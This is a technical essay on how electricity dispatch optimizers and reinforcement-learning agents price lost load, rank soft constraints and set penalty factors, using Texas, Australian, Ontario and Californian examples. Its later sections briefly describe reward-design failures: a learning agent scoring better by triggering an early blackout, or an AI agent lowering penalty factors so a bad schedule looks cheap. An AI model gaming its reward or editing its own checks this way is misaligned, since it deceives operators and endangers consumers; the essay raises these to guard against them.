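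NERA also questions whether to quote V per megawatt-hour. British customers value avoiding a power cut more in winter than in summer, yet the winter value per megawatt-hour is lower because they use more electricity then. Suppose that avoiding an hour's outage is worth £12 to a household in winter, when it uses 1 kWh an hour, and £10 in summer, when it uses 0.5 kWh. V is then £12,000/MWh in winter and £20,000/MWh in summer. An optimizer that had to cut off one megawatt-hour would choose winter, when it would disconnect 1,000 households at a cost of £12,000, over summer, when it would disconnect 2,000 at a cost of £20,000. That choice is correct if the amount of energy is fixed, but if the number of households is fixed, the optimizer should choose summer, because each household loses £10 instead of £12.

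The Australian Energy Regulator's (AER's) *Values of customer reliability* (2024) gives separate values for households, businesses and very large businesses rather than a single national figure. In their willingness-to-pay study for the regulator, CaPPRe and Synergies Economic Consulting (2024) also divided households by climate zone and remoteness. AER found that values had risen since 2019 for all but one group of households and fallen sharply for businesses, especially in industry. An objective that still used the 2019 values would therefore protect factories too much relative to homes. AER's *Values of Customer Reliability 2025 Annual Adjustment* (2025) raised the values by 3.81% for inflation in December 2025.

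### Prices that rise as reserves shrink

Each extra megawatt of reserve is worth less than the one before, because it guards against a less likely combination of failures. A reserve demand curve turns this into a price. Let LOLP(R) be the probability of a shortage when R megawatts of reserve remain, and p the price of energy. One more megawatt of reserve is then worth about

LOLP(R) × (V − p).

The formula subtracts p because generating from the reserve costs money. With V at $5,000 and p at $60, a 1% chance of a shortage makes the extra megawatt worth $49, and a 50% chance makes it worth $2,470. Until December 2025, Texas added an amount like this to its real-time energy price. The American Clean Power Association (2024) gives the curve's maximum as $5,000/MWh and its minimum reserve level as 3,000 MW. High prices are meant to increase supply and reduce consumption before the operator has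 to disconnect anyone.

The hardest test of the Texas approach came in February 2021, when a winter storm froze power plants and disrupted gas supplies. ERCOT began ordering power cuts early on 15 February, and they peaked at 20,000 MW. The price ceiling was $9,000/MWh, but the price fell to about $1,200/MWh at times that day because the dispatch program only had to supply consumers who were still connected.

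For example, the two-plant grid can supply 140 MW when there is no line limit. If demand is 150 MW and the operator disconnects 20 MW of it, D in the dispatch problem becomes 130 MW. Plant B then has 10 MW to spare, so the price is $60/MWh even though some consumers have no power.

The Public Utility Commission of Texas responded by ordering ERCOT to count the disconnected demand when setting prices, which put them at $9,000. This is an administered scarcity price, one that a regulator imposes because the ordinary calculation doesn't produce it. ERCOT stopped ordering power cuts just before midnight on 17 February but held the price at $9,000 until 9:00 on 19 February. Potomac Economics, the firm that monitors the Texas market, estimated that the 33 extra hours cost $16 billion and asked the commission to correct the prices, but the commission refused. ERCOT argued that high prices kept plants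 running and large industrial users offline while the grid recovered. The Texas Supreme Court upheld the commission's orders in 2024.

The $16 billion was mostly a transfer from buyers to sellers, so it would not appear in an objective that counts production costs. No price could have gotten electricity from a frozen plant, or from one whose gas supplier had lost power. Texas lowered the ceiling to $5,000 in January 2022, so it now uses a V of about $35,000 for planning and a much lower V in its market prices. The reserve in the example breaks even at a V of $8,000, so a planner would buy it, but an optimizer using the market's V would not.

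On 5 December 2025 ERCOT began choosing energy and reserves together every five minutes. Previously it fixed in advance which plants would hold reserves, then dispatched energy around them. *Real-Time Co-optimization + Batteries Education* (Maggio, 2024) illustrates the difference with two generators. Generator 1 offers energy at $30/MWh and reserve at $10, and generator 2 offers energy at $50 and reserve at $20. Generator 1's remaining capacity is held as reserve, so under the old design the next megawatt-hour has to come from generator 2 at $50. The new design can move a megawatt of reserve to generator 2 for an extra $10 and take the energy from generator 1 at $30, for a total of $40.

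The new design also replaced the single curve with a separate one for each type of reserve. When capacity is short, the program gives up the slower reserves first, because their curves have lower prices. The regulator required the new curves to reproduce the old curve's pricing. In *Staff's Response to the 2024 State of the Market Report*, Basaran (2025) reports the market monitor's objection that this keeps each reserve's price from reflecting its contribution to reliability. The monitor also notes that Texas had adjusted the old curve over time to secure revenue for generators and to protect consumers from extreme costs. Basaran, who works for the regulator, considers any departure from the old curve a significant policy decision. An AI developer who takes V from the Texas curves is therefore using a value that was set by political compromise and not measured.

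Early results are good, but the new curves have barely been tested. *Real-Time Co-optimization Plus Batteries (RTC+B) Program* (Drake, 2026) reports that fewer transmission limits were binding than in the month before the change and that ERCOT will review the shape of the curves. During a winter storm in January 2026, average day-ahead reserve prices peaked at more than $100 per megawatt per hour, according to ESS News' *Winter Storm Fern*. The grid got through the storm, but participants quoted in Energy Risk's *Ercot reforms ace winter but Iran conflict and summer pose bigger test* expected summer to be the real test. In August, *Overview of 2025 State of the Market Report for ERCOT* (McDonald, 2026) described shortage pricing under the new curves as minimal.

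McDonald, who directs the market monitor, reports that the old shortage-pricing curve added an average of $7.46/MWh to prices in 2021 and $0.02 in 2025. Available reserves rose from an average of about 5,000 MW between 2016 and 2022 to more than 11,000 MW in 2025, mostly because of new solar plants and batteries. ERCOT has also held extra reserves since the 2021 storm, partly by ordering plants to start outside the market. McDonald argues that this excess suppresses energy prices and so weakens the incentive to build new capacity.

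ERCOT answers that the reserve figure covers only a single moment, while batteries run down and wind and sunshine vary. McDonald counters that if those risks were substantial, shortages would have become more common, but they have become much rarer. This is good evidence about ordinary bad days but weak evidence about a storm that comes once in several decades, because a few years without such a storm would look the same whether or not the grid was ready for one.

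### Blackouts that an average hides

The two plans below have the same expected unserved energy, but plan A has a small blackout about once every ten years, and plan B has a huge one about once every thousand years.

| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a blackout in a year | 10% | 0.1% |
| Size and length | 500 MW for 2 hours | 5,000 MW for 20 hours |
| Energy lost in the blackout | 1,000 MWh | 100,000 MWh |
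| EUE per year | 100 MWh | 100 MWh |
| Expected cost per year at $10,000/MWh | $1 million | $1 million |
| LOLE per year | 0.2 hours | 0.02 hours |
| Average loss in the worst 1% of years | 1,000 MWh | 10,000 MWh |

An optimizer that minimizes expected cost, whether a solver or a learning agent, rates the two plans equally. One that follows an LOLE standard ranks plan B higher. Yet the operator can rotate plan A's blackout among neighbourhoods, while plan B's blackout leaves many people without heating, water or medical equipment for most of a day.

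A constant V also understates the harm of a long blackout. In the Texas survey, cutting off a megawatt for eight hours costs $83,480, and the next eight hours add $133,816. Official values often don't cover outages long enough to show this. AER's values cover outages of up to 12 hours, and it plans separate work on longer ones. In England, Electricity North West's *Methodology for estimating the costs of long duration supply interruptions* (2025) starts from the value of lost load and adds ten household costs, because the standard figure omits harms specific to long outages.

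One remedy is a chance constraint, which limits the probability of a bad outcome. If L(x) is the unserved energy under plan x, the constraint is

P(L(x) > ℓ) ≤ ε.

With ℓ at 5,000 MWh and ε at 1%, plan A passes because it never loses that much. Plan B also passes, because its blackout has a probability of 0.1%. Plan B would still pass if the blackout were a hundred times larger, since a chance constraint limits how likely a loss above ℓ is, not how large it can be.

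Conditional value at risk (CVaR) does take size into account. It is the average loss in the worst cases, where α sets how bad a case must be to count. With α at 99%, it covers the worst 1% of years. The general formula is

CVaR_α(L) = the minimum over t of { t + E[max(L − t, 0)] / (1 − α) }.

For plan A, every one of the worst 1% of years has a 1,000 MWh blackout, so CVaR is 1,000 MWh. For plan B, a tenth of those years have the 100,000 MWh blackout and the rest have none, so CVaR is 10,000 MWh. A designer can cap this figure with a constraint or charge for it in the objective:

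minimize cost(x) + V·EUE(x) + β·CVaR_α(L(x)).

Here β is the extra amount that society would pay to avoid a megawatt-hour of loss in the worst cases. The surveys above don't measure it, so somebody has to choose it. The choice of α also matters, because at 90% the two plans no longer differ in CVaR, which is 1,000 MWh for both.

CVaR also depends on the simulations and, like any risk measure, can't account for a storm they leave out. In 1,000 simulated years, there is a 37% chance that plan B's blackout never appears, in which case the plan looks perfect. Simulations that treat failures as independent are more likely to miss blackouts, because they underestimate how often plants fail together. If two plants each have a 1% chance of failing in a given hour, the chance of losing both is 0.01% if the failures are independent, but it can be as high as 1% if the same cold spell causes both.

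Texas now has a standard that limits the frequency, length and size of blackouts. ERCOT (2024) explained that planning by frequency alone may underestimate what extreme events require. Under the Texas Administrative Code, simulations must show no more than one loss-of-load event in ten years on average, and the longest must last less than 12 hours, with a 1% exceedance tolerance. The amount of demand cut must also stay within what the operator can safely rotate among consumers. Warnken, in *Triple metrics for resource adequacy*, defines the tolerance as the share of simulations that may contain an event beyond the limit, which makes the limit a chance constraint. The length limit would therefore not rule out Plan B's 20-hour blackout, which appears in 0.1% of simulated years, or a repeat of February 2021 if the model assigned it a low enough probability.

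### A price or a fixed standard

Any fixed standard implies a value of lost load, V. One more megawatt of capacity saves one megawatt-hour in each hour of shortage, so if it costs K a year, it is worth buying as long as LOLE × V is greater than K. The best LOLE is therefore K/V. CMS gives the British government's estimate of K as £49/kW, or £49,000 a year per megawatt. With NERA's V of £23,271/MWh, the best LOLE would be 2.1 hours a year. The actual standard of three hours implies a V of about £16,300/MWh, assuming the two figures are in comparable prices.

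The amount of capacity Britain buys implies a much higher value. The Panel of Technical Experts' *Report on the NESO Electricity Capacity Report 2026* (2026) observes that ministers and the system operator, NESO, have in practice preferred more security than the standard requires since 2014. NESO's *Winter Outlook 2025–26* (2025) put LOLE for that winter below 0.1 hours. If the last megawatt cost £49,000, that level of security makes sense only if V is above £490,000/MWh. The implied value is lower to the extent that cheaper, existing plants provided the margin, but the comparison shows how much practice can differ from an official value when nobody has to state the price.

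That is a good argument for pricing reliability. A price makes the trade-off visible and lets the optimizer buy more reserve in hours when it is cheap and less when it is expensive. It also gives a plan credit for any improvement in reliability, whereas under a standard, a plan that narrowly fails is unacceptable and one that narrowly passes gets no credit for doing better.

The argument for a fixed standard is that nobody knows V well enough to rely on it alone. Estimates from a single survey differ by a factor of 168 between types of customer, and they are least reliable for the long blackouts that matter most. A standard can limit long blackouts directly, and it protects people who can't afford to pay much for reliability. It is also easier to audit, because a regulator can check a simulated plan against a 12-hour limit without having to agree on the cost of exceeding it.

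Most designers will need both a price on lost supply, for everyday decisions about reserves, and a standard that includes a measure of the worst cases, for decisions about what to build and keep available. The two have to be consistent. In Texas, a planner who values lost supply at $35,000/MWh may call for plants that cannot recover their costs in a market whose curves are based on $5,000/MWh. Basaran describes those curves as one of the tools the commission can use if its 2026 assessment finds that the grid will miss the standard.

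## Turning limits into constraints and ranking which may be broken

Besides the price of lost supply, an objective has to cover line ratings, reserve requirements, how fast plants can change output, and many other limits. An optimizer can satisfy all of them on most days, but sometimes they conflict, and whoever wrote the objective has already decided, knowingly or not, which limit will be broken.

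### Why nearly every limit is soft

In the two-plant grid, plant A offers 80 MW at $20/MWh over a 70 MW line, and plant B, next to the consumers, offers 60 MW at $60/MWh. If demand rises to 135 MW, the consumers can get only 70 + 60 = 130 MW. If every limit is a hard constraint, no solution exists. The solver returns an error, and the plants have no instructions for the next five minutes, just when operators most need a schedule. Bad data can cause the same error on a quiet day, for example if the operator's records list a running plant as switched off.

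Market operators therefore make nearly every limit soft. The solver may exceed a limit, but each megawatt of excess adds a penalty to the cost:

minimize Σ cᵢ·pᵢ + Σ πₖ·vₖ

subject to flow on line k ≤ Fₖ + vₖ and vₖ ≥ 0 for every line.

Here Fₖ is the line's limit, vₖ the overload and πₖ the penalty factor. The constraint on meeting demand can take the same form, with v as the load shed and π as the value of lost load.

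At 100 MW of demand, each megawatt of overload saves $40, the line's shadow price. A $30 penalty is too low to prevent overloading, so the solver overloads the line by 10 MW, using all of A's remaining capacity. A $50 penalty does prevent it. In general, a soft constraint works like a hard one as long as its penalty exceeds the hard constraint's shadow price.

At 135 MW the solver has to break a constraint. Sending a megawatt-hour above the line's limit costs $20 plus the penalty, while cutting a megawatt-hour of demand costs the value of lost load. If that value is $10,000/MWh, the solver overloads the line when the penalty is below $9,980 and cuts 5 MW of demand when it is above.

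| Demand | Penalty on the line | Output of A | Output of B | Overload | Demand cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 MW | $30 | 80 MW | 20 MW | 10 MW | 0 |
| 100 MW | $50 | 70 MW | 30 MW | 0 | 0 |
| 135 MW | $50 | 75 MW | 60 MW | 5 MW | 0 |
| 135 MW | $12,000 | 70 MW | 60 MW | 0 | 5 MW |

The better outcome depends on the line. If the overloaded line switches off, B can supply only 60 MW and 75 MW of demand goes unserved. A certain cut of 5 MW is better if the overload creates more than a 5/75, or 6.7%, chance of the line switching off (assuming both outages would last equally long and the line is safe within its limit). Many lines can carry 7% more than their limit for a while because they heat up slowly. A limit that prevents voltage collapse may not be safe to exceed even briefly.

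### What the Australian engine gives up first

Australia's operator publishes its whole ranking. AEMO's *Schedule of Constraint Violation Penalty Factors* (2024) lists 50 types of constraint, with a factor for each and usually the reason for its rank. The cost of a violation is

factor × market price cap × megawatts of violation.

The market price cap is the highest price that the market allows. Nearly all the factors are above 1, so the engine uses every available offer, however expensive, before it breaks a limit. These are the main ranks:

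| Factor | Limit | What breaking it means |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Flows between regions that lose money | The market pays out more than it collects |
| 4 to 10 | Frequency reserves | Frequency recovers more slowly after a failure, or varies more in normal running |
| 30 | Thermal security limits | A line could overheat, usually over much longer than five minutes |
| 35 | Stability security limits, including voltage | Voltage or power flows could become unstable |
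| 150 | Balance of supply and demand | Consumers lose power |
| 360 | Limits protecting equipment | Equipment could be damaged |
| 1,155 | How fast a plant can change output | The schedule asks for something the plant cannot do |

The engine first gives up money, then the reserves that steady the frequency, then the margins that keep lines safe and the grid stable. It disconnects consumers only after that, but before it risks damaging equipment. It breaks plants' physical limits last, because a schedule that does so is useless.

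The engine therefore gives up protection against the next failure before it cuts off anyone's power. The risk that something else will fail in the meantime is reasonable to take for a few minutes, but not for a whole evening. AEMO ranks thermal limits below stability limits for a similar reason: thermal limits usually allow well over five minutes to respond.

Suppose the price cap is $20,000/MWh and the two-plant line has a thermal security limit. At 135 MW of demand, a 5 MW overload costs 30 × 20,000 × 5 = $3 million and cutting 5 MW costs 150 × 20,000 × 5 = $15 million, so the engine overloads the line. If the limit instead protects equipment, the overload costs $36 million and the engine cuts demand. The factors only set the order in which constraints are broken, and doubling them all would leave that order unchanged, apart from the few set below the price cap. The dollar amounts don't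 measure harm. A factor of 150 puts lost supply at $3 million/MWh, far above the system-wide values in the surveys.

The values in the table took effect on 30 June 2024. AEMO's *Policy and process documentation* lists a newer version of the schedule, dated 2 December 2025, so designers should check that version before copying a number. *Update to Constraint Violation Penalty (CVP) Factors* (McArdle, 2025) reproduces a notice of two changes that took effect in September 2025. AEMO added a constraint for periods of very low demand, with a factor of 3, and adjusted the penalties on plants' energy limits because they could conflict with the capacity plants had offered. Neither change affects the factors in the table.

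### Why penalties add up

A ranking can fail even when every factor is in the right order, because one action can break several limits at once. A plant near its maximum output can't also promise that capacity as reserve. Australia has five "raise" services, which increase supply when the frequency falls. Four respond to a failure, within one second (factor 9), six seconds (8), 60 seconds (6) and five minutes (4), and the fifth handles normal variations (10). If a plant provides all five, one more megawatt of energy from it can take a megawatt from each, at a total penalty of

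9 + 8 + 6 + 4 + 10 = 37.

With a load-shedding factor of 36, the engine would cut off consumers to keep the reserves, although each reserve on its own ranks far below load shedding. AEMO allowed for four plants having this conflict at once. Four times 37 is 148, so it set the load-shedding factor at 150. With a fifth plant the sum would be 185, and the engine would again cut off consumers to keep the reserves.

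Other odd-looking values in the schedule have the same origin. When AEMO orders a plant to run for security reasons, the order has a factor of 755 because it may have to override both the output the owner fixed (380) and the capacity the owner declared available (370), which add up to 750.

Penalties can add up in ways that override the ranking. Giving up all five reserves on a plant carries a total penalty of 37, compared with 30 or 35 for breaking one line limit, so the engine will break the line limit first, even though each reserve ranks below it. AEMO also ignored accumulated reserve penalties when it set the factors for mandatory restrictions on plants' offers. It wanted to keep the values small, and it judged the conflict unlikely because the restrictions usually apply when demand is high and the reserve problem usually arises when demand is low.

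New constraints change the sums, so adding a reserve product can change when consumers lose power unless somebody rechecks the whole list. AEMO added the one-second services to the schedule in 2023 and revised the load-shedding entry in February 2024 to allow for four plants.

Exchange rates between limits also matter. Suppose that cutting 1 MW of demand takes only 0.1 MW off an overloaded line, because most of that power arrives by other routes. Removing 1 MW of overload then means cutting 10 MW of demand. At the Australian factors, this costs 10 × 150 = 1,500, compared with 360 for breaking a limit that protects equipment, so a solver would break the limit. The ranking holds only where each megawatt cut relieves the limit by at least 150/360, or 0.42 MW. To guarantee the intended order, the penalty on a limit has to exceed

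Σ aⱼ·πⱼ,

where πⱼ is the penalty on each lower-ranked limit j and aⱼ is the number of megawatts by which the solver must break j to save one megawatt on the higher-ranked limit.

### Re-runs and prices

Penalties can also end up in the price of electricity, because the price is the cost of supplying one more megawatt. In the Australian version of the two-plant example, the next megawatt comes from A over a line that is already overloaded. It costs $20 plus a penalty of $600,000, so the calculated price is $600,020/MWh. This price has no economic meaning, because it comes from a factor chosen only to rank the constraints.

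Australia removes such penalties by solving the problem again. Under AEMO's *Over-Constrained Dispatch Rerun Process Document* (2011), a re-run starts automatically if the first solution breaks a network limit or a regional reserve requirement and a price reaches the market's cap or floor. The program relaxes each broken limit by the size of the violation plus 0.01 MW and solves again. In the example, the line limit becomes 75.01 MW, so A can send that much, B has 0.01 MW to spare, and the price falls to B's $60. The extra 0.01 MW ensures that a plant's offer sets the price. Only the prices come from the re-run, and plants still follow the first solution because they have already received their instructions.

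If the automatic re-run fails, the program tries more re-runs. If those fail too, staff have until the end of the next business day to step in, and they sometimes change penalty factors. In one sample notice, a South Australian price falls from $12,500 to $9,000/MWh. AEMO sized its database assuming that re-runs occur 1% of the time, or about three five-minute intervals a day.

The case for re-runs is that nobody should pay a price based on an arbitrary ranking number. But the price can then fall back to $60 while a line is overloaded, which gives consumers and battery operators no reason to help. The Australian procedure limits this problem in long emergencies. When AEMO has been intervening in the market for more than 30 minutes and a network limit has been broken throughout, the pricing calculation ranks that limit above load shedding. Prices in the regions short of power then rise to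 the cap, which reflects the need to disconnect consumers.

### Penalties in Ontario and Texas

Ontario uses separate penalties for schedules and for prices. IESO, the province's grid operator, described the price penalties in November 2024 while preparing a redesigned market. They are meant to represent the most the market would pay to fix a violation, so they are far smaller than the Australian ones. The penalty on a transmission line is $2,300 (Canadian) per megawatt for an overload of up to 2% of the limit and $8,000 per megawatt beyond that. A 5 MW overload on the 70 MW line would cost 1.4 × 2,300 + 3.6 × 8,000 = $32,020. The lower penalty keeps the effect of a trivial overload on prices modest, while the higher one covers everything the operator might have to do about a serious overload, including load shedding.

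Reserve shortages are also priced in steps. The price starts at $250 for the first shortfall in 30-minute reserve and rises to $1,900 for the last of the fastest reserve. The prices add up because a shortage of fast reserve is also a shortage of the slower kinds.

IESO derived its penalties from past market prices, and in one case the result conflicted with its ranking of the limits. In 2019, it calculated a penalty of about $500 for breaking the limit on how much net imports may change from one hour to the next. Recalculating with five years of data gave about $100. That would have ranked the limit below the 30-minute reserve, which matters less for reliability, so IESO kept $500. When past prices conflict with the intended ranking, the ranking should take priority, because a misplaced penalty makes the engine break the wrong limit.

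Texas lets the penalties feed directly into local prices but caps them by setting a maximum shadow price for each limit. The program breaks a limit when keeping within it would cost more than the cap. Under ERCOT's *Methodology for Setting Maximum Shadow Prices for Network and Power Balance Constraints* (2025), the state's utility commission must approve both the method and the dollar value of every cap.

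Capping the penalty for exceeding each limit doesn't cap the total price. A calculation in ERCOT's *NPRR Comments* (2025) gives a price of about $24,481/MWh at one location at 6:55 on the morning of 19 February 2025, when the system-wide price was $495. Extra power there would have relieved many overloaded lines at once, and each line could add as much as $3,500 to the price, so at least seven lines were contributing. That is almost five times the $5,000 ceiling that Texas adopted after the 2021 storm. Such a price creates a very strong incentive for a battery there to discharge, which is useful if the lines are separate problems but excessive if several of the limits describe the same bottleneck.

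Some overloads have no solution at any price, because no plant the program controls can relieve them. ERCOT treats these limits separately and reviews them every year. Its *Change to maximum shadow prices for constraints previously determined as irresolvable* (2025) announced new shadow price caps from 1 January 2026. The method is still changing, and ERCOT's *PRS Report* (2026) recommends a revision to match the procedure operators follow when activating a constraint.

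### California, August 2020

California's power cuts of August 2020 show what can happen when two calculations rank the same limits differently. On the evening of 14 August, during an extreme heat wave, CAISO ordered utilities to disconnect about 1,000 MW. About 492,000 customers lost power for 15 minutes to two and a half hours. The next evening it ordered cuts of about 500 MW, and 321,000 customers lost power.

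CAISO investigated the August 2020 outages with two state agencies, the utilities commission (CPUC) and the energy commission (CEC). Their *Preliminary Root Cause Analysis* (2020) found three contributing causes and no single root cause: the heat exceeded what planners had prepared for, planning targets had not kept up with the need for power in the early evening, and some practices in the day-ahead market made the shortage worse. The final analysis confirmed these findings, according to CAISO's *Final Root Cause Analysis of the August 2020 Outages Posted* (2021). The software was a conventional optimizer, and its role in the outages falls under the third cause.

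The trouble began when companies that buy power for Californian consumers scheduled 3,386 MW less than the actual peak for 14 August and 3,434 MW less for 15 August. Traders also made financial offers of supply that were not backed by any power plant, which is legal and normally helps to align day-ahead and real-time prices. Together, these inputs made it look as if California had power to spare, and the day-ahead market accepted large exports to neighbouring grids.

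A second step, called residual unit commitment, should have caught the problem. It replaces the scheduled demand with CAISO's own forecast, removes the financial offers and checks whether the plan is physically possible. The check solves the problem twice:

- The scheduling run followed a prescribed order of priorities. When supply was too low, it cut exports before it relaxed the power balance, the constraint that supply must meet demand.
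- The pricing run, designed to produce prices consistent with a $1,000 cap on bids, relaxed the power balance and left the exports in place. A likely reason is that penalties squeezed towards a cap are too close together to preserve a ranking.

Relaxing the power balance in a plan means counting on electricity that no plant will generate. This was harmless as long as the final schedules came from the scheduling run. In 2014, CAISO began taking both schedules and prices from the pricing run, because the two had sometimes been inconsistent. It also applied the change to residual unit commitment, where it served no purpose because that step doesn't produce energy schedules that have to match a price. As a result, in August 2020 residual unit commitment approved exports that California did not have the power to supply.

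According to CAISO (2020), those exports, accepted the day before, then had priority in real time over supply to Californian consumers. Their penalty prices were $1,050 and $1,100/MWh, depending on whether they had their own capacity behind them. The *Report on system and market conditions, issues and performance* (2020) by CAISO's Department of Market Monitoring found that CAISO cut only about 90 MW of exports on 14 August and 30 MW on 15 August, while thousands of megawatts continued to flow out.

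It is uncertain how many consumers a correct check would have protected. Gas plants with 1,400 to 2,000 MW of capacity were unavailable, and sudden plant failures helped to trigger the cuts on both days. CAISO, CPUC and CEC also give reasons for not cutting exports at the last minute. Operators would have needed to know the priority of each export, some imports were possible only because exports were flowing the other way, and neighbours who lost power might have refused to send emergency supplies. All three reasons favour getting the ranking right a day earlier, when neighbours still have time to make other plans.

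Starting with the 5 September market, CAISO went back to using the scheduling run for this check. The market monitor believes that this and a related change to export priorities were key to improving supply from 5 to 7 September, when conditions were similar and nobody lost power. That view is reasonable, but the evidence for it is weak because voluntary conservation and other measures also helped prevent further cuts after 15 August.

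The cuts also followed a different order from the Australian one. CAISO disconnected consumers because its reserves had fallen below a mandatory minimum of about 6% of demand, whereas the Australian engine gives up reserves before it disconnects consumers. The comparison is loose, because CAISO's cuts were an operator's order under a reliability standard and the Australian order is a setting in a five-minute calculation. Still, copying the Australian factors into a Californian optimizer would reverse a public policy without anyone stating the change.

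### Choosing the penalty factors

1. Write the order in words before choosing any numbers, and have it approved by whoever answers for reliability. It has to say where load shedding belongs. Which consumers lose power is a separate decision.

2. Find the minimum for each penalty, which is the most that breaking the limit could save. In the two-plant grid this is $40. If shifting a megawatt from one plant to another changes the flow on a line by only 0.1 MW, relieving the line by one megawatt takes 10 MW of changes, and the minimum is $400.

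3. Estimate the harm for limits that compete with load shedding. If a 5 MW overload has a 1% chance of disconnecting 75 MW for an hour, the expected loss is 0.75 MWh. At $10,000/MWh this is $7,500, or $1,500 for each megawatt of overload, and the solver should keep the consumers connected. At a 10% chance the penalty is $15,000, and it should cut the 5 MW. Where the danger rises quickly with the size of the violation, use steps, as Ontario does.

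4. Check the sums. For each limit, list the lower-ranked limits that one action could break together, and set the penalty above their weighted total. Solvers have limited numerical precision, so the factors can't be spread out indefinitely. An alternative is to solve in stages, first minimizing violations of the most important limit, then fixing that result and moving to the next. This guarantees the order without any factors, but it takes longer, and it would black out a city to avoid a trivial overload if the line ranked higher.

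5. Decide separately which penalties may affect prices, and take the schedule from the calculation that has the full ranking. Australia does this for its physical dispatch, and California returned to it for its day-ahead check.

6. Run cases that have no feasible solution and look at which limits the solver breaks. Repeat this whenever somebody adds a constraint. Real violations are informative too. In Western Australia, AEMO has to publish the number, frequency and type of relaxed constraints every quarter.

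7. Control who can change the factors. AEMO may modify them during operation in eastern Australia to correct unreasonable results. For urgent changes in Western Australia it has to publish its reasons, and AEMO's *Urgent Changes to the Dispatch Algorithm* records an adjustment to two penalties on 4 December 2025. An AI agent that sets up dispatch problems should read the penalties from a table that it cannot edit, because lowering a penalty is an easy way to make a bad schedule look cheap.

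### When a limit should be hard

A limit should be hard if breaking it is impossible or never acceptable, and if the optimizer can always find a solution without breaking it. Plant A's 80 MW capacity meets both conditions. A schedule that takes 90 MW from A cannot be carried out, and the solver can always cut demand instead, provided that the problem includes load shedding at a price.

With a hard line limit, the solver can also find a solution as long as it can cut demand. But the designer then accepts cutting off any number of consumers to prevent any overload, even one that exists only in the data. Suppose someone enters the line's rating as 7 MW instead of 70. At 100 MW of demand, consumers could get only 60 + 7 = 67 MW, so a solver with a hard limit would disconnect 33 MW because of a typo. With a $1,500 penalty instead, it would keep everyone connected and report a 33 MW overload, which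 an operator could check against the line's meter.

This is a good reason to follow the Australian approach in a large market engine and give even physical limits a very high penalty, with an alarm whenever the solution breaks one. The result is the same as with a hard constraint when the data is right, and the engine still produces a schedule when the data is wrong. Hard limits are better suited to a small program with few inputs, such as a run-time check that stops a battery from charging beyond its safe level. A learning agent needs such a check because a penalty in its reward discourages violations but can't rule them out.

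## Writing the reward for a learning dispatch agent

A solver is given every limit each time it runs. If hot weather cuts the rating of the line in the two-plant grid from 70 MW to 60 MW, the operator changes one number and the next schedule stays within the new rating. A reinforcement-learning agent instead learns the limits in training, from the drop in reward when a schedule breaks one, and afterwards applies its policy without checking them. If the agent doesn't observe the line's rating, or if the rating never changed during training, it will keep sending 70 MW down the line.

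Engineers use learning agents for dispatch mainly because they are fast. A trained neural network turns the state of the grid into a schedule through a series of matrix multiplications. *Learning the Optimal Power Flow* (Wolgast and Nieße, 2024) reports a speedup of several orders of magnitude over conventional solvers for optimal power flow, which is the dispatch problem with the physics of the network included. Reinforcement learning also needs no solved examples to learn from. But engineers have to build every limit into the agent's reward, its training data or a restriction on the actions it can take.

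### Two ways to put limits into a reward

Let J be the cost of a schedule and P the total penalty for the limits it breaks. The penalty form subtracts both:

R = −J − P.

The valid-only form rewards low cost only when the schedule meets every limit:

R = k − J if the schedule meets every limit, and R = −P if it doesn't,

where k is a fixed offset. Of the nine papers that Wolgast and Nieße compared, five used the penalty form and three the valid-only form.

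In the two-plant grid with 100 MW of demand, the cheapest safe schedule costs $3,200 an hour. Using all of plant A's output costs $2,800 but overloads the line by 10 MW, which adds a $300 penalty at $30 per megawatt. The table also includes a safe but wasteful schedule that runs plant B at its maximum and costs $4,400.

| Reward | Cheapest safe schedule (A 70, B 30) | Overload (A 80, B 20) | Wasteful safe schedule (A 40, B 60) |
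|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty form, $30 | −3,200 | −3,100 | −4,400 |
| Penalty form, $50 | −3,200 | −3,300 | −4,400 |
| Valid-only form, $30, no offset | −3,200 | −300 | −4,400 |
| Valid-only form, $30, offset 4,000 | 800 | −300 | −400 |

In the penalty form, a penalty of $30 per megawatt is too low because each megawatt of overload saves $40. The valid-only form without an offset fails by a much wider margin because it ignores the fuel cost of any schedule that breaks a limit. No penalty per megawatt can fix this, since an overload of a tenth of a megawatt would still incur almost no penalty. The offset fixes it by raising the safe schedule's reward to 800.

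Even with an offset of 4,000, the wasteful safe schedule scores below the overload. An agent that has so far tried only those two would learn to prefer the overload. The offset has to be at least as large as the highest cost of any safe schedule, which is $4,400 here, to rank every safe schedule above every unsafe one.

The sign of the reward also matters when a failure ends the simulation. At −3,200 an hour, the cheapest safe schedule scores −76,800 over a day. If a blackout in the first hour ends the day with a penalty of 10,000, the agent scores far better by causing the blackout. The designer can add a penalty for every hour that a failure cuts short, or give the agent a positive reward for every hour that the grid keeps running.

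### Why a learner needs a higher penalty than a solver

For a solver, a penalty works like a hard limit once it exceeds the shadow price, which is $40 on this line. This assumes the schedule lands exactly on the limit. A neural network only approximates the best schedule, so plant A's output will be a little above or below the best-scoring level.

Suppose the agent can shift its aim but can't remove the error. Aiming 1 MW higher saves $40 every time, and it adds the penalty π only when the line is over its limit. The average reward is highest where the two effects balance:

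40 = π × P(overload), so P(overload) = 40/π.

A $50 penalty is enough to keep a solver within the line's limit, but the best-scoring agent still overloads the line 80% of the time. A $400 penalty reduces this to 10%, and a $4,000 penalty reduces it to 1%. The overloads will be small if the agent's errors are small, so frequent overloads matter less for a thermal limit than for one that protects voltage.

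With the valid-only form, the reward drops suddenly at the limit, so errors have a different effect. With an offset of 4,000, a schedule exactly at the limit scores 800 and one just above it scores about zero. An agent whose errors reach 2 MW does best by aiming for 68 MW, which costs an extra $80 an hour and keeps the line within its rating.

### An early comparison of the two forms

Wolgast and Nieße tested both forms in 2024 with DDPG, a learning algorithm from 2015. In the simpler task, the agent set the reactive power of five generators on a small low-voltage grid. In the harder one, it dispatched 42 generators on a high-voltage grid with 372 buses (the points where lines, plants and consumers connect). For the penalty form, they used either a standard penalty or one ten times higher. For the valid-only form, they based the offset on either the average or the worst cost in 1,000 random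 trials. They trained each variant ten times and tested the trained agents on 6,720 unseen situations.

Rewards that produced cheaper schedules also produced more invalid schedules, which break at least one limit. The standard penalty gave the lowest costs and the most invalid schedules on both tasks. The valid-only form with the worst-case offset gave the highest costs and usually the fewest invalid schedules. In the dispatch task, however, two of the ten runs with this reward ended with 26% and 69% of schedules invalid. Wolgast and Nieße suggest that the very large offset destabilized training. A designer who trained only one agent with this reward would have had a one-in-five chance of such a failure.

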